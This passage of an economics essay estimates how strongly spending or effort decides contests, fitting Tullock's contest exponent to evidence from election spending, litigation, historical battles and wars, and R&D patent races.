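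Equal effects for both sides can support either formula, depending on whether the effect is measured per dollar or per percentage increase in spending. The ratio form predicts equal effects per percentage increase. Under this form, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the candidate's own spending, so if the incumbent spends 2.5 times as much as the challenger, the challenger's extra dollar should have 2.5 times the effect of the incumbent's. The difference form predicts equal effects per dollar, even when one side spends far more than the other.

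Green and Krasno's estimates of 4.9 and 4.5 points per $100,000 were effects per dollar, so taken at face value they support the difference form, but the better fit of the logarithmic version weakens that reading. Gerber's finding of roughly equal effects in Senate races would support the difference form if the effects were equal for each extra dollar, and the ratio form if they were equal for the same percentage increase in spending.

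## Litigation: legal spending, lawyers and verdicts

In theory, a lawsuit is a good example of a Tullock contest. Two sides pay lawyers and experts, a judge or jury picks a winner, and in most American cases neither side gets its legal costs back. But nobody appears to have published a regression of verdicts or awards on both sides' fees, hours or numbers of lawyers. Estimates of r therefore have to rely on cases where one side had a lawyer, or a better one, and on how much litigants choose to spend.

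The main obstacle to estimating how far spending decides lawsuits is that legal bills are private. A regression needs both the verdict and what each side spent, but courts seldom publish the spending. Most disputes also settle, and those that reach trial are an unrepresentative sample. Waldfogel's *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* contrasts two theories of which disputes do. If cases go to trial when the plaintiff happens to be more optimistic than the defendant, the plaintiffs' win rate moves towards 50% as trials become rarer, however many of the original claims were strong. If one side is better informed and goes to trial only when it expects to win, the win rate moves towards 0 or 100%. Either kind of selection pushes the estimate of r towards zero.

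The strength of the case can also bias the estimate. Lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer strong claims, which can bias it upwards, as in football. A company that fears a strong claim may hire a bigger legal team, which can bias it downwards, as in House races.

### Merits and money

The standard contest model of a trial comes from Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*. If the plaintiff spends x, the defendant spends y, and F is the defendant's true degree of fault on a scale from 0 to 1, the plaintiff wins with probability

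p = F x^r / (F x^r + (1 − F) y^r)

so the odds are

p / (1 − p) = F / (1 − F) × (x / y)^r

With equal spending, the plaintiff's chance of winning is F. The merits, F/(1 − F), are the standing advantage λ of this contest. They are separate from spending because the facts of the dispute exist before anyone hires a lawyer and neither side can buy more of them, though paying someone to find a useful document counts as spending. A defendant with a weak case can still make up for it by spending more. If F is 0.7, the plaintiff is a 2.3 to 1 favourite at equal spending, and the defendant needs 2.3 times the plaintiff's budget to make the trial even at r = 1, or 5.4 times at r = 0.5.

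Hirshleifer and Osborne judge outcomes by the total cost of litigation and by whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, which they call justice. If both sides have the same amount V at stake and choose their budgets at the same time, each spends r V p(1 − p), where p is the plaintiff's probability of winning. Because the budgets are equal, p equals F. A higher r therefore raises both sides' spending without changing the plaintiff's chance of winning. For a $1 million claim with F at 0.7, each side spends $105,000 at r = 0.5 and $210,000 at r = 1.

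This changes when the stakes differ. A defendant who also fears copycat claims may have twice as much to lose as the plaintiff has to gain, and will spend twice as much. The plaintiff's chance of winning then falls from 70% to 62% at r = 0.5 and to 54% at r = 1. An analyst would also need differences in stakes like these to estimate r.

Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that in this model enough money can win any case, whereas in a real court even unlimited argument may fail. In their alternative, part of each side's argument is weak and the opponent can exploit it. The simplest version is

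p = (a x + (1 − b) y) / (x + y)

where a and b, both between 1/2 and 1, are the solid fractions of the plaintiff's and defendant's arguments. If both are 0.8, the plaintiff's chance always lies between 20% and 80%. A plaintiff who spends twice as much as the defendant wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a Tullock exponent of 0.58. Tullock's formula with that exponent would give a plaintiff with ten times the defendant's budget a 79% chance, but Osório and Luppi's formula gives 75%. The gap widens as the budgets become more unequal, so an exponent from evenly funded trials could overstate what a very rich litigant can achieve.

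### With and without a lawyer

Several studies record whether each side had a lawyer. The most detailed, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl's *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (2013), covers 814 pay disputes between New Jersey municipalities and their public-safety workers, mostly police, from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The paper compares the results with those of three earlier studies, which covered arbitrations over dismissed workers, child custody cases in two California counties, and civil claims in Pittsburgh.

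| Outcome | Neither side has a lawyer | Only this side | Only the opponent | Both | Both, predicted from odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer wins pay dispute | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% | 45% |
| Union wins dismissal case | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% | 66% |
| Share of claim awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% | 49% |

In the pay disputes, the employer's odds of winning are 0.69 to 1 when neither side has a lawyer and 2.45 to 1 when only the employer has one, so a lawyer multiplies them by 3.5. A lawyer for the union multiplies the union's odds by 3.0.

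The last column tests the trial model's assumption that the merits and each side's input multiply the odds. If each side's lawyer multiplies its own odds by a fixed factor, the first three columns determine the fourth, and the prediction is within about a percentage point in the first three rows. Ashenfelter and colleagues' simpler assumption, that lawyers add or subtract a fixed number of percentage points, gives 49% for the pay disputes, but the actual figure was 45%. The Pittsburgh row fits badly, but it shows the share of the claim that plaintiffs recovered, not their chance of winning.

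None of this gives a value for r, because r also depends on how much more a represented side puts in. In the pay disputes,

r = log(3.5) / log(k)

where k is the represented side's input relative to what it would have been without a lawyer. If k is 2, r is 1.8. If k is 10, r is 0.55, and if k is 100, r is 0.27. A side without a lawyer still puts something in, since its own officials prepare and present the case. Employers without a lawyer won 19% of their cases against unions that had one.

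Part of a lawyer's effect may come from choosing a friendlier arbitrator or talking a client out of an extreme proposal, rather than from extra input. From 1978 to 1983, the gap between the two sides' proposals was about 0.6 percentage points smaller when the employer had a lawyer, but the difference later disappeared. After controlling for the proposals, Ashenfelter and colleagues still found that a lawyer on either side moved the employer's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

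They could not rule out that lawyers avoid weak cases, but argue that this matters less in pay disputes, where a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable demand. It matters more in the custody data, because the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted physical custody, as almost every mother did.

The New Jersey cases allow a rough estimate of r when both sides have lawyers. Legal fees were typically about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. If the employer spent three times as much as the union, and the two sides were otherwise as evenly matched as they were without lawyers, the employer's odds should have risen by a factor of 3^r. They rose from 0.69 to 0.82, which gives an r of 0.15. The standard error is about 0.25, so any value from 0 to about 0.65 is consistent with the data. A smaller gap in fees would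 give a higher estimate.

### Randomly assigned lawyers

Philadelphia has a natural experiment that deals with the selection problem. Since April 1993, the court has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, and judges have appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Some defendants later changed lawyers because of a conflict of interest or because they found the money to hire their own, so Anderson and Heaton used the original assignment as an instrument for who actually represented the defendant.

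They found that the public defenders cut the chance of a murder conviction by 11 percentage points (standard error 5.6), from 56.5%, and the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, from 26.2%. An ordinary regression on the same cases, with controls for criminal history and the charges, missed the effect on murder convictions entirely. Earlier studies of defence lawyers usually relied on controls of this kind.

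A defendant's odds of avoiding a murder conviction were 0.77 to 1 with an appointed lawyer and 1.20 to 1 with the public defenders, or 1.56 times as high. The prosecution's budget cancels out of this ratio if prosecutors spend the same against both kinds of lawyer. To convert the ratio into an exponent, we would only need to know how much more the defenders spent, but Anderson and Heaton lacked the data to calculate the defenders' cost per case.

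The appointed lawyers' pay is public and was very low. They received $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial and $400 for each full day in court, so a week-long trial paid about $4,000. The defenders assigned two salaried lawyers to every case, with investigators and other specialists as needed. Lawyers cost about $42,000 per case in federal cases where the defendant was eligible for the death penalty but prosecutors did not seek it. If the Philadelphia defenders spent that much, r would be about 0.19. If they spent twice as much as the appointed lawyers, it would be 0.64.

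Both figures are calculated as if money caused the whole improvement, but the flat fee also gave appointed lawyers no financial reason to prepare. Defendants with public defenders were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, usually in exchange for a lesser charge, so part of the improvement probably came from negotiation before trial.

Other researchers have randomised offers of legal help. Ashenfelter and colleagues report that a 2012 study by Greiner and Pattanayak found modestly better outcomes in appeals to state administrative law judges. They also cite a 1972 experiment with juvenile defendants and a 2001 experiment with tenants, both of which found significant benefits. The effect of an offer is smaller than the effect of a lawyer, because some people turn the offer down and others find a lawyer without it. Estimating an exponent from these experiments would also require figures for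 what each side spent.

### Legal budgets and the size of the prize

The alternative is to infer r from how much litigants spend relative to what they can win, using r = 4x/V for an even case. Investor–state arbitration, in which foreign companies sue governments under investment treaties, is a good source because tribunals often publish both sides' costs. A review of 324 such cases on JD Supra, which carries law firms' articles, gives average costs of $6.0 million for claimants and $4.9 million for states. *Costs, Damages and Duration in Investor-State Arbitration* (Kryvoi and Hrcka, 2021) gives a similar average for states, $4.7 million.

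| Dispute and assumed prize | Value of prize | Spending | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor–state, average claim | $719 million | $6.0 million (investor), $4.9 million (state) | 0.03 for both |
| Investor–state, average award to winners | $111 million | the same | 0.22 (investor), 0.18 (state) |
| Investor–state, average award in the review's 2012 edition | $76 million | $4.4 million (investor) | 0.23 |
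| New Jersey pay dispute, 40 officers | $150,000 | $5,000 (union), up to $15,000 (employer) | 0.13 (union), up to 0.40 (employer) |

(The claim and award in the first two rows exclude the enormous Yukos cases against Russia.)

The average award is a better measure of the prize than the average claim, since claimants ask for much more than they expect to get. The New Jersey row uses Ashenfelter and colleagues' figure of $2,000 to $3,000 for the present value of a 1% raise for one officer, and a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the two proposals, which was typical by 1984. The size of the force is an assumption, and assuming 100 officers instead would cut both exponents by more than half.

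These estimates assume an even contest. If both sides knew that one of them had a 90% chance of winning, the investor–state exponent would rise to about 0.54, because both have less reason to spend when the result is nearly certain. The true r would be lower than the table shows if litigants spend more than the theory predicts, as laboratory players usually do, or if a state is defending its policies as well as its money.

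In some cases, the loser has to pay the winner's legal bill, which encourages both sides to spend more. American University Washington College of Law's *Why is Investment Arbitration So Expensive?* reports law professor Susan Franck's finding that winning investors were more likely than winning states to recover their costs. That may be one reason investors spend more, so the difference in budgets may not be due only to a difference in stakes.

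If the loser always paid both sides' costs, two equal litigants would each spend

x = rV / (2(1 − r))

and the investor–state figures would imply an r of about 0.09 instead of 0.2. The formula has another consequence. At r = 0.5 each side spends half the value of the claim, and a plaintiff with an even chance can expect to gain nothing by suing. Osório and Luppi credit this result to Farmer and Pecorino, who showed in 1999 that trials under a loser-pays rule occur in the standard model only if r is below 1/2.

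Trials take place in England and the many other countries where the loser pays the winner's costs. Osório and Luppi conclude that the standard model with r = 1 is wrong for litigation and propose their own formula, but a low r could also explain these trials. With a and b both at 2/3, their formula predicts that each side spends a quarter of the claim's value, the same as Tullock's formula at r = 1/3. The argument for a low r is suggestive at best, because courts often reimburse only part of the winner's costs and overconfident litigants may go to trial even when the theory predicts they won't.

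### Checking the estimate against results

The closest thing to a direct comparison of spending and results also comes from investor–state cases. According to a summary on the law firm website International Arbitration, one study found that the claimant's lawyers charged nearly twice as much, apparently compared with the state's lawyers, in cases that investors won, and about half as much as the state's in cases that states won.

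If the log of the spending ratio is normally distributed with the same standard deviation s in both groups, r is the difference between the groups' average logs divided by s². That difference is log 4, or 1.39, so r is 1.4 if s is 1 and 0.6 if s is 1.5. If r were 0.2 and s were 1, the two groups' ratios would differ by only about 22%.

The summary doesn't give s, but a plausible value makes this estimate several times as large as the one from spending choices. Investors with strong claims probably found it easier to finance an expensive case, and some lawyers may have charged a bonus for winning. Both would raise the estimate even if spending had no effect on the result, as hidden strength does in football. The 0.6 to 1.4 range is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

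Changes in spending over time could provide another check. BIICL, the British institute that published Kryvoi and Hrcka's study, reports that states' median costs were 32% lower than in cases published between 2013 and 2017, while investors' costs stayed roughly the same. If the spending ratio in individual cases changed by the same proportion, an investor who previously had an even chance should now win 52% of the time at r = 0.2 and 60% at r = 1. But measuring a win rate to within a few percentage points takes several hundred cases, and states may have spent less because their cases became easier to defend.

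For litigation, the exponent r most plausibly lies between about 0.1 and 0.5, so spending twice as much as the other side would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even case to between 52% and 59%. This estimate is less certain than those for football or House races because it rests mostly on spending choices and on guesses about the cost of a defence team. It also applies only when both sides already have competent lawyers. In New Jersey, hiring a lawyer multiplied a side's odds by 3.5, which at r = 0.2 would take more than 500 times the input, so a first lawyer evidently helps far more than further spending does.

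## War: battles and whole wars

Military historians have counted soldiers for centuries, so records of battles, unlike those of most lawsuits, show both who won and what each side put in. The input is usually troops, not money, so most of the estimates are exponents on troop strength. There is much less evidence on how far a government's spending decides a whole war.

### Troops and combat power

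The main estimates come from *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009), which fits Tullock's formula to two sets of battles. The older set covers 315 battles from a 1908 compilation by Bodart, which gives the winner, the loser and the size of each army. Of these battles, 108 belong to the War of the Spanish Succession and 29 to the Great Northern War, both fought almost entirely after 1700, although Hwang describes the set as seventeenth-century European battles. The armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 men, with a median of 15,000.

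Neither army in such a list is naturally side 1, so Hwang randomly coded each battle as a win or a loss. The regression also controls for which armies fought and in which war, since some armies were better than others. The estimate of r is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12. When Hwang instead entered every battle twice, once from each side, and corrected the standard error for the repetition, the estimate was 0.80.

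The other set comes from the Second World War. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, built a large database of historical battles and rated each side's "combat power", starting with men and weapons and adjusting for circumstances such as terrain and defensive position. Using the ratio of the two sides' combat power as the input, and controlling for whether the army was Allied or German, Hwang estimates an r of 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68.

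That standard error is probably too small. Hwang counts 188 observations, but the smallest combat-power ratio, 0.1326, is the reciprocal of the largest, 7.54, and the median is exactly 1, as would happen if 94 engagements each appeared twice, once from each side. In that case the standard error should be about 0.96, and the 95% interval for r runs from about 1.5 to 5.3. That is still entirely above the interval for the older battles, 0.47 to 0.94.

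| Advantage in the input | Chance of winning, troop numbers (r = 0.70) | Chance of winning, combat power (r = 3.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 52% | 58% |
| 50% more | 57% | 80% |
| Twice as much | 62% | 91% |
| Three times as much | 68% | 98% |

In the older data, armies with twice as many men as the enemy lost nearly two in five battles. In the Second World War, forces with twice the enemy's combat power lost about one in eleven.

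### The formula that fits battles

Hwang also tested whether battles follow the ratio form or the difference form, using a formula that contains both:

log(p1 / p2) = κ (x1^(1−ρ) − x2^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

Here x1 and x2 are the sizes of the two armies, κ measures decisiveness, and ρ determines how the formula compares the sizes. At ρ = 0 the right-hand side is κ(x1 − x2), the difference form. As ρ approaches 1, it approaches κ log(x1/x2), the ratio form with r = κ.

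If the enemy receives one more soldier, side 1 needs (x1/x2)^ρ more soldiers to keep its chance of winning unchanged. If side 1 is twice as large as the enemy, it needs one extra soldier at ρ = 0, about 1.4 at ρ = 0.5 and two at ρ = 1. Hwang calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation, and later used the same formula in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012) to study how states divide their resources between arms and production.

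For the older battles, Hwang estimates ρ at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. This is about five standard errors from the difference form and well under one from the ratio form. Estimates range from 1.00 to 1.28 in four alternative versions, which drop very large armies, control for battles at a garrison, leave out the controls for wars, or keep only the major powers.

The fitted formulas show why the data can tell the two forms apart here.

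| Armies | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 50.5% | 62% |
| 20,000 against 10,000 | 55% | 62% |
| 110,000 against 100,000 | 55% | 52% |
| 200,000 against 100,000 | 88% | 62% |

In the difference form, adding a few thousand men has the same effect for a small army as for a huge one. A two-to-one advantage in a small battle would then barely matter, but in the actual battles it did. These battles vary enough in size to reveal the problem, unlike most data sets on contests. By Hwang's log-likelihoods, the actual results are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form. Still, the ratio form picks the right winner only slightly more often, in 213 of the 315 battles compared with 206 for the difference form.

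Nobody can run this test on the Second World War data, because Dupuy's records for that war contain only the ratio of combat power, not each side's amount (Jia and Skaperdas, *Technologies of Conflict*, 2011).

### Why the two exponents differ so much

Hwang's estimates may mean that war became more decisive between 1700 and 1944. Hwang leans towards this reading, and observes that only in the Second World War data does being slightly stronger bring the large advantage that Hirshleifer considered typical of warfare. Warfare did change in that time. Rotte and Schmidt, whose work Jia and Skaperdas review, divide the years since 1600 into seven periods of military technology, and the two sets of battles share none of these periods.

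But the estimates differ in their inputs as well as their wars. A troop count measures only numbers, while combat power also includes weapons, position and other circumstances, so combat power should predict the winner better in any century. If the difference in inputs explains the whole gap, the strength exponent s was 3.42 in the older battles too. Since r = e × s, e was then 0.70/3.42, or about 0.21, and an army with twice the men had only 15% more combat power.

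An e of 0.21 looks implausibly low for men and muskets, but it describes only armies that met in battle. If outnumbered generals fought only when they had better troops or better ground, the difference in numbers would overstate the difference in strength. For this to produce an e of 0.21, an army outnumbered two to one would typically have to be 1.7 times as strong per man. Commanders who accepted battle at such odds may well have had an advantage of that kind, though perhaps not one so large on average.

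Unmeasured quality that was unrelated to numbers is a much weaker explanation. It would act as extra luck and flatten the relationship between numbers and victory, but to turn 3.42 into 0.70, the quality ratio between the two armies would have to be about nine to one at one standard deviation. Even at the most favourable ends of both 95% intervals, it would have to be more than three to one.

Combat-power scores may also overstate r, because the people who built the database knew who had won. Dupuy concluded from 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943–44 that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. That judgement is based on results, so if any of it entered the scores, they partly reflect the outcomes they are meant to explain, and the estimate of r is too high.

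Feedback during the contest can distort battle data as well as basketball data, although Jia and Skaperdas expect it to matter less in large battles than in small ones. If a recorded army includes reinforcements sent because the battle was going badly, the estimated exponent on troop numbers is too low.

Fitting the model to raw troop numbers from the Second World War engagements would be the best way to separate differences in warfare from differences in measurement. If r came out near 0.7 there too, most of the gap would be due to the input. Hwang had only combat-power ratios for that war, so he could not do this. The selection of battles and the richer input probably explain much of the difference, but the data do not show how much.

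### Lanchester's laws

Hwang's estimates say how often the larger army wins but not how numbers produce victory. The best-known theory of the process is that of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published equations in 1916 for the rate at which two armies destroy each other. If every soldier can see and aim at the enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

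where x and y are the numbers of soldiers still fighting, φ is the effectiveness of each soldier in x, and κ is the effectiveness of each soldier in y. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that φx² − κy² stays constant throughout the battle. Side x therefore wins if φx² is larger than κy² at the start. This is the square law, because fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each soldier.

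The linear law applies when soldiers can't see their targets, as when an army fires into a forest that hides guerrillas. A larger hidden force then also suffers more hits, because more men stand in the way:

dx/dt = −κxy and dy/dt = −φxy

Now φx − κy stays constant, and numbers and quality count equally.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 700 of the same quality until one side has nobody left, the larger army wins with 714 survivors under the square law (the square root of 1,000² − 700²) and 300 under the linear law. To fight on equal terms, an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective under the square law and twice as effective under the linear law.

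Lanchester's equations contain no luck, so the stronger side always wins and r is infinite under both the square law and the linear law. In r = e × s, the square law sets e, the power to which numbers are raised to give strength, at 2 and the linear law sets it at 1, while s is infinite. Hwang describes a more general version by Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, who applied the equations to fights between animals. Their version lets e take any value between 1 and 2, because they found that the two laws tend to be mixed.

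Some theorists treat each casualty as random. Hwang notes that Lanchester's equations approximate this random process well when armies are large and unevenly matched. Under the linear law with equal quality, the next soldier to fall is equally likely to come from either side, so the case is simple enough to work out by hand. The larger army wins if the smaller one runs out of men first.

| Armies | Chance that the larger army wins | Effective r |
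|---|---|---|
| 10 against 9 | 59% | 3.6 |
| 100 against 90 | 77% | 11 |
| 1,000 against 900 | 99% | 43 |

If chance only affected who got hit, it would average out over thousands of men on each side, as luck does over a long series of games, and an 11% advantage would make victory practically certain. Luck of this kind therefore cannot explain an exponent of 0.70. The luck that decides real battles must affect a whole army at once, as weather, a commander's mistake or a sudden panic does.

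Evidence for the laws themselves comes mainly from studies of casualties. Hwang cites Engel (1954) and Samz (1972), who verified Lanchester's law with combat data from Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces captured in 1945. A good fit supports the equations as a description of how losses accumulate, but it provides little evidence about r, because one battle has one winner and the analyst chooses φ and κ to match that battle.

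### Leadership, morale and numbers

Most military historians and political scientists who study the quality of armies have concluded that it matters more than size. According to Hwang's summary, Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that the key to modern battles is "force employment", the doctrine and tactics an army uses. An army that uses its forces badly may gain almost nothing from superior numbers. Dupuy held a similar view about technology. In a passage that The Dupuy Institute quotes, he wrote that weapons had always been important but that the quality of soldiers is what wins wars.

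Rotte and Schmidt (2002) estimated the effects of these factors with a probit model of whether the attacker won, using data from Dupuy's organisation on battles since 1600. The model includes the ratio of attacking to defending troops and historians' ratings of each side's leadership, morale and other qualities. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce the results. The right-hand column below compares these effects with Hwang's estimate by showing how many times more troops an army would need, at r = 0.70, to raise its chance of winning an even battle by the same number of percentage points.

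| Advantage for the attacker | Gain in chance of winning | Equivalent increase in troops at r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Better leadership | 45 points | 16 times |
| Better morale | 27 points | 4.8 times |
| Better intelligence | 26 points | 4.5 times |
| Better logistics | 20 points | 3.2 times |
| Surprise | 14 points | 2.3 times |

Better training, better technology and the defender's posture made no difference that Rotte and Schmidt could distinguish from zero.

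The force ratio had a smaller but clear effect. Raising it by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, added about 5 points. At the average ratio in the data, 2.16 to 1, this corresponds to an r of about 0.45. Hwang's estimate of 0.70 implies a gain of about 6 points for the same step, so the two studies roughly agree despite covering different periods and using different formulas. Rotte and Schmidt conclude that numerical superiority has remained crucial throughout the last four centuries, along with leadership, morale and surprise, although their study is sometimes taken as evidence that skill has made numbers unimportant.

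The ratings of human qualities are less reliable than the troop counts, because historians who know that an army won are likely to rate its general highly. Reiter and Stam, who used the same data in 1998, replied that such a bias would produce extremely strong correlations between the ratings and the results, and that only a few relationships were significant. Their argument is weaker for leadership, whose effect of 45 points is the largest in the model and more than nine times its standard error. Hindsight would produce such a result, so the leadership figure is best treated as an upper limit.

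Reiter and Stam studied whether democracies fight better. They found that more democratic states tended to have better leadership and more initiative on the battlefield, but no better logistics, intelligence or technology. If so, some of the advantage λ comes from a state's political system and would persist from battle to battle, which is one reason to control for the identity of the army, as Hwang did.

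### Whole wars

A war consists of many battles, so its exponent should be higher than a single battle's. If the side with twice the troops wins 62% of battles, it wins 77% of wars decided by the best of nine independent battles. The effective exponent rises from 0.70 to about 1.8. Real wars don't follow this model exactly, but defeat in one battle often weakens an army for the next, which should help the stronger side further.

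The evidence on whole conflicts does not show this. Political scientists usually measure relative power with the capability ratio, one state's share of the two states' combined score on an index of population, industry, soldiers and military spending. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. (These are confrontations between states that involve at least a threat of force, and most of them stop short of war.)

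Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine learning to the same underlying data and built a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better. Material resources therefore do help predict who will win, but the standard ratio loses most of that information because it combines the components the same way for every pair of states and every period. Their score doesn't follow Tullock's formula, so it gives no estimate of the exponent r, but its better predictions mean that the capability ratio's failure is weak evidence that r is close to zero.

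A large economy can also lose because it commits little of its strength. A state with ten times its enemy's resources that sends a tenth of them to a distant war fights at parity. In the two world wars, by contrast, the main powers mobilised nearly everything they had, and *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of quantitative history, reports that new data on those wars highlight the importance of resources in deciding them. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, reaches a similar result for the Pacific War with a model of attrition, in which a war ends when one side can no longer fight or chooses to quit. With few parameters, the model reproduces the pattern of Japanese and American shipping losses. Like the Iwo Jima studies, it explains destruction within one war and cannot show how often the side with more resources wins.

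The closest thing to an estimate of the spending exponent for wars comes from Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*. They combined military budgets with data on armed conflicts since 1948, and looked at the roughly 30% of conflicts that had a clear victor. In 193 observations of a country in a conflict, each unit of log spending in the year the conflict ended went with a 2.8-point higher chance of victory (standard error 1.5). A country that spent twice as much as another was therefore about 2 points more likely to win. The average chance was 61%, so the implied exponent is

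r = 0.028 / (0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.24. (The introduction to the paper links a 12% rise in spending to a 0.52% higher chance of victory. A later passage attributes the same 0.52% to a 1% rise, but the coefficient matches the 12%.)

This is a weak guide to r, because the regression includes only the country's own spending, not its enemy's. Many of the enemies are rebel groups, for which spending data rarely exist. If big spenders face stronger enemies, the estimate is too low. For example, if a country with twice the budget typically fought an enemy with 1.4 times the budget, the true exponent would be 0.24, twice the estimate. Benmelech and Monteiro also compared the countries within each conflict, which is closer to what Tullock's formula requires. The effect stayed positive but was statistically significant only when they added up spending over longer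 periods.

Spending seems to affect casualties more reliably than it affects who wins, perhaps because a side that loses fewer soldiers can still give up first. When Benmelech and Monteiro compared countries in the same conflict, those that had spent 12% more over the previous ten years lost about 3% fewer soldiers. By the same estimate, a side with twice the spending would lose about 18% fewer.

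Exponents inferred from military budgets are also low, but they depend on a guess about the prize. Countries in Benmelech and Monteiro's data spend an average of 2.7% of GDP on their armed forces. If two equal states arm against each other for a prize worth their combined annual output, r = 4x/V gives an exponent of 0.05. If the prize is only the fifth of each country's output that a conqueror could seize, the exponent is 0.27. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because most of these countries are not about to fight anyone.

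### Wars that nobody fights

Coe and Dalton (2023) point out that nearly all states arm nearly all the time, while wars are very rare. They estimate that arming cost the world at least three times as much as war did between 1960 and 2008. Almost all military spending therefore goes to contests that never lead to a battle, so any regression on battles or wars uses an unusual minority of contests.

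Theorists have long asked why that minority fights. War destroys things that both sides want, so if they agreed on who would win and how destructive the war would be, the weaker side could concede what it expected to lose and both would be better off. Benmelech and Monteiro, like Hwang, cite James Fearon's 1995 answer that states may conceal how strong or determined they are, or may be unable to promise credibly that they won't exploit a settlement later. Concealed strength leads to war most easily when the sides are close enough for both to believe they might win, because a plainly outmatched state is more likely to give way.

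Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, derives this pattern from a model without negotiation. Two sides choose how much force to commit, the difference form determines the winner, and one side may value victory more than the other. Each combination of values has a single equilibrium, which is one of four types. If neither side values victory enough, both commit nothing and there is peace. If one side values it far more, that side commits enough force to make resistance pointless, and the other submits. The model produces insurgency or war only when the values are closer.

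In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force in the field, while the weaker side usually commits nothing and occasionally attacks with more force than the stronger side has deployed. Data on clashes alone would therefore show the weaker side with the larger force each time. A regression on each side's national resources would then link victory to having fewer resources, even though the force present in each clash affected the outcome exactly as in the formula.

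Battles have a similar filter, because an outnumbered general can often avoid fighting. If the true exponent on numbers is 1.5, an army outnumbered two to one has a 26% chance of winning on neutral ground. But if outnumbered generals fight only where terrain or surprise gives them at least a 40% chance, the larger army wins at most 60% of the two-to-one battles in the record, and the estimated exponent is at most 0.58. The filter was probably stronger in the older data, because an army in 1700 could march away or shelter behind fortifications, whereas a division on a continuous front in 1944 usually had to fight whoever attacked it. This may partly explain why Hwang's exponent is so much lower for the older battles.

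Military strength can also deter conflict, though Benmelech and Monteiro find only a modest effect. A 12% increase in military spending is associated with about a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. They think this understates the effect, because governments spend more when they expect conflict. The effect appears in democracies but not in autocracies, where higher spending is associated with slightly more conflict. They suggest that autocracies are more likely to arm in order to attack.

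An exponent on troop numbers of 0.45 to 0.8 is reasonable for predicting the winner of a battle that both generals have chosen to fight. It gives an army with twice the men a 58% to 64% chance of winning. Reinforcements for an army already committed to battle probably matter more than these historical estimates suggest, because the enemy has already chosen its ground and can't adjust its quality to match the new arrivals.

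## R&amp;D: patent races, drug discovery and prize competitions

Large companies publish their R&D spending every year, so it is easier to observe than legal bills or the cost of a war. The contests themselves are harder to observe, because two firms working on the same invention may not know about each other until one files for a patent, and the loser often drops the project without telling anyone. Very few data sets therefore record both who won a research race and what each side spent. Most of the evidence is on how spending changes the rate at which a firm makes discoveries, and a short theoretical argument converts that relationship into r.

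### From the rate of discovery to r

Suppose a firm that spends x makes a particular discovery at the random rate

h = a x^e

In any short interval dt, the firm then has a chance h dt of succeeding, however long it has already been trying. If two firms race, the chance that neither has succeeded by time t is exp(−(h1 + h2)t). Firm 1 wins if it succeeds at some moment before firm 2 has done so. Adding up that chance over all moments from zero onwards gives

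p1 = ∫ h1 exp(−(h1 + h2)t) dt = h1 / (h1 + h2) = x1^e / (x1^e + x2^e)

This is Tullock's formula with r = e. If 10% more money raises a firm's rate of discovery by about 5%, r is 0.5. If one firm is more productive than the other, the a's don't cancel, and their ratio becomes the standing advantage λ. The economist Glenn Loury published a model of this kind of race in 1979, and *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) showed that such races and Tullock's contest are the same game.

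A different model of research, published by Fullerton and McAfee in 1999, gives r = 1. Each firm tries out ideas of random quality and enters its best one. If every idea comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the best of all, so a firm with 20 of the 30 ideas wins two times in three. When effort is measured in money instead of ideas, r is still 1 if every idea costs the same to try, and lower if later ideas cost more.

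Research contests often end without a winner. The best vehicle in the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the American military's research agency, covered 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, add a minimum standard to the Fullerton–McAfee model. If H is the chance that a single idea falls short and the firms try n1 and n2 ideas,

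p1 = n1 / (n1 + n2) × (1 − H^(n1 + n2))

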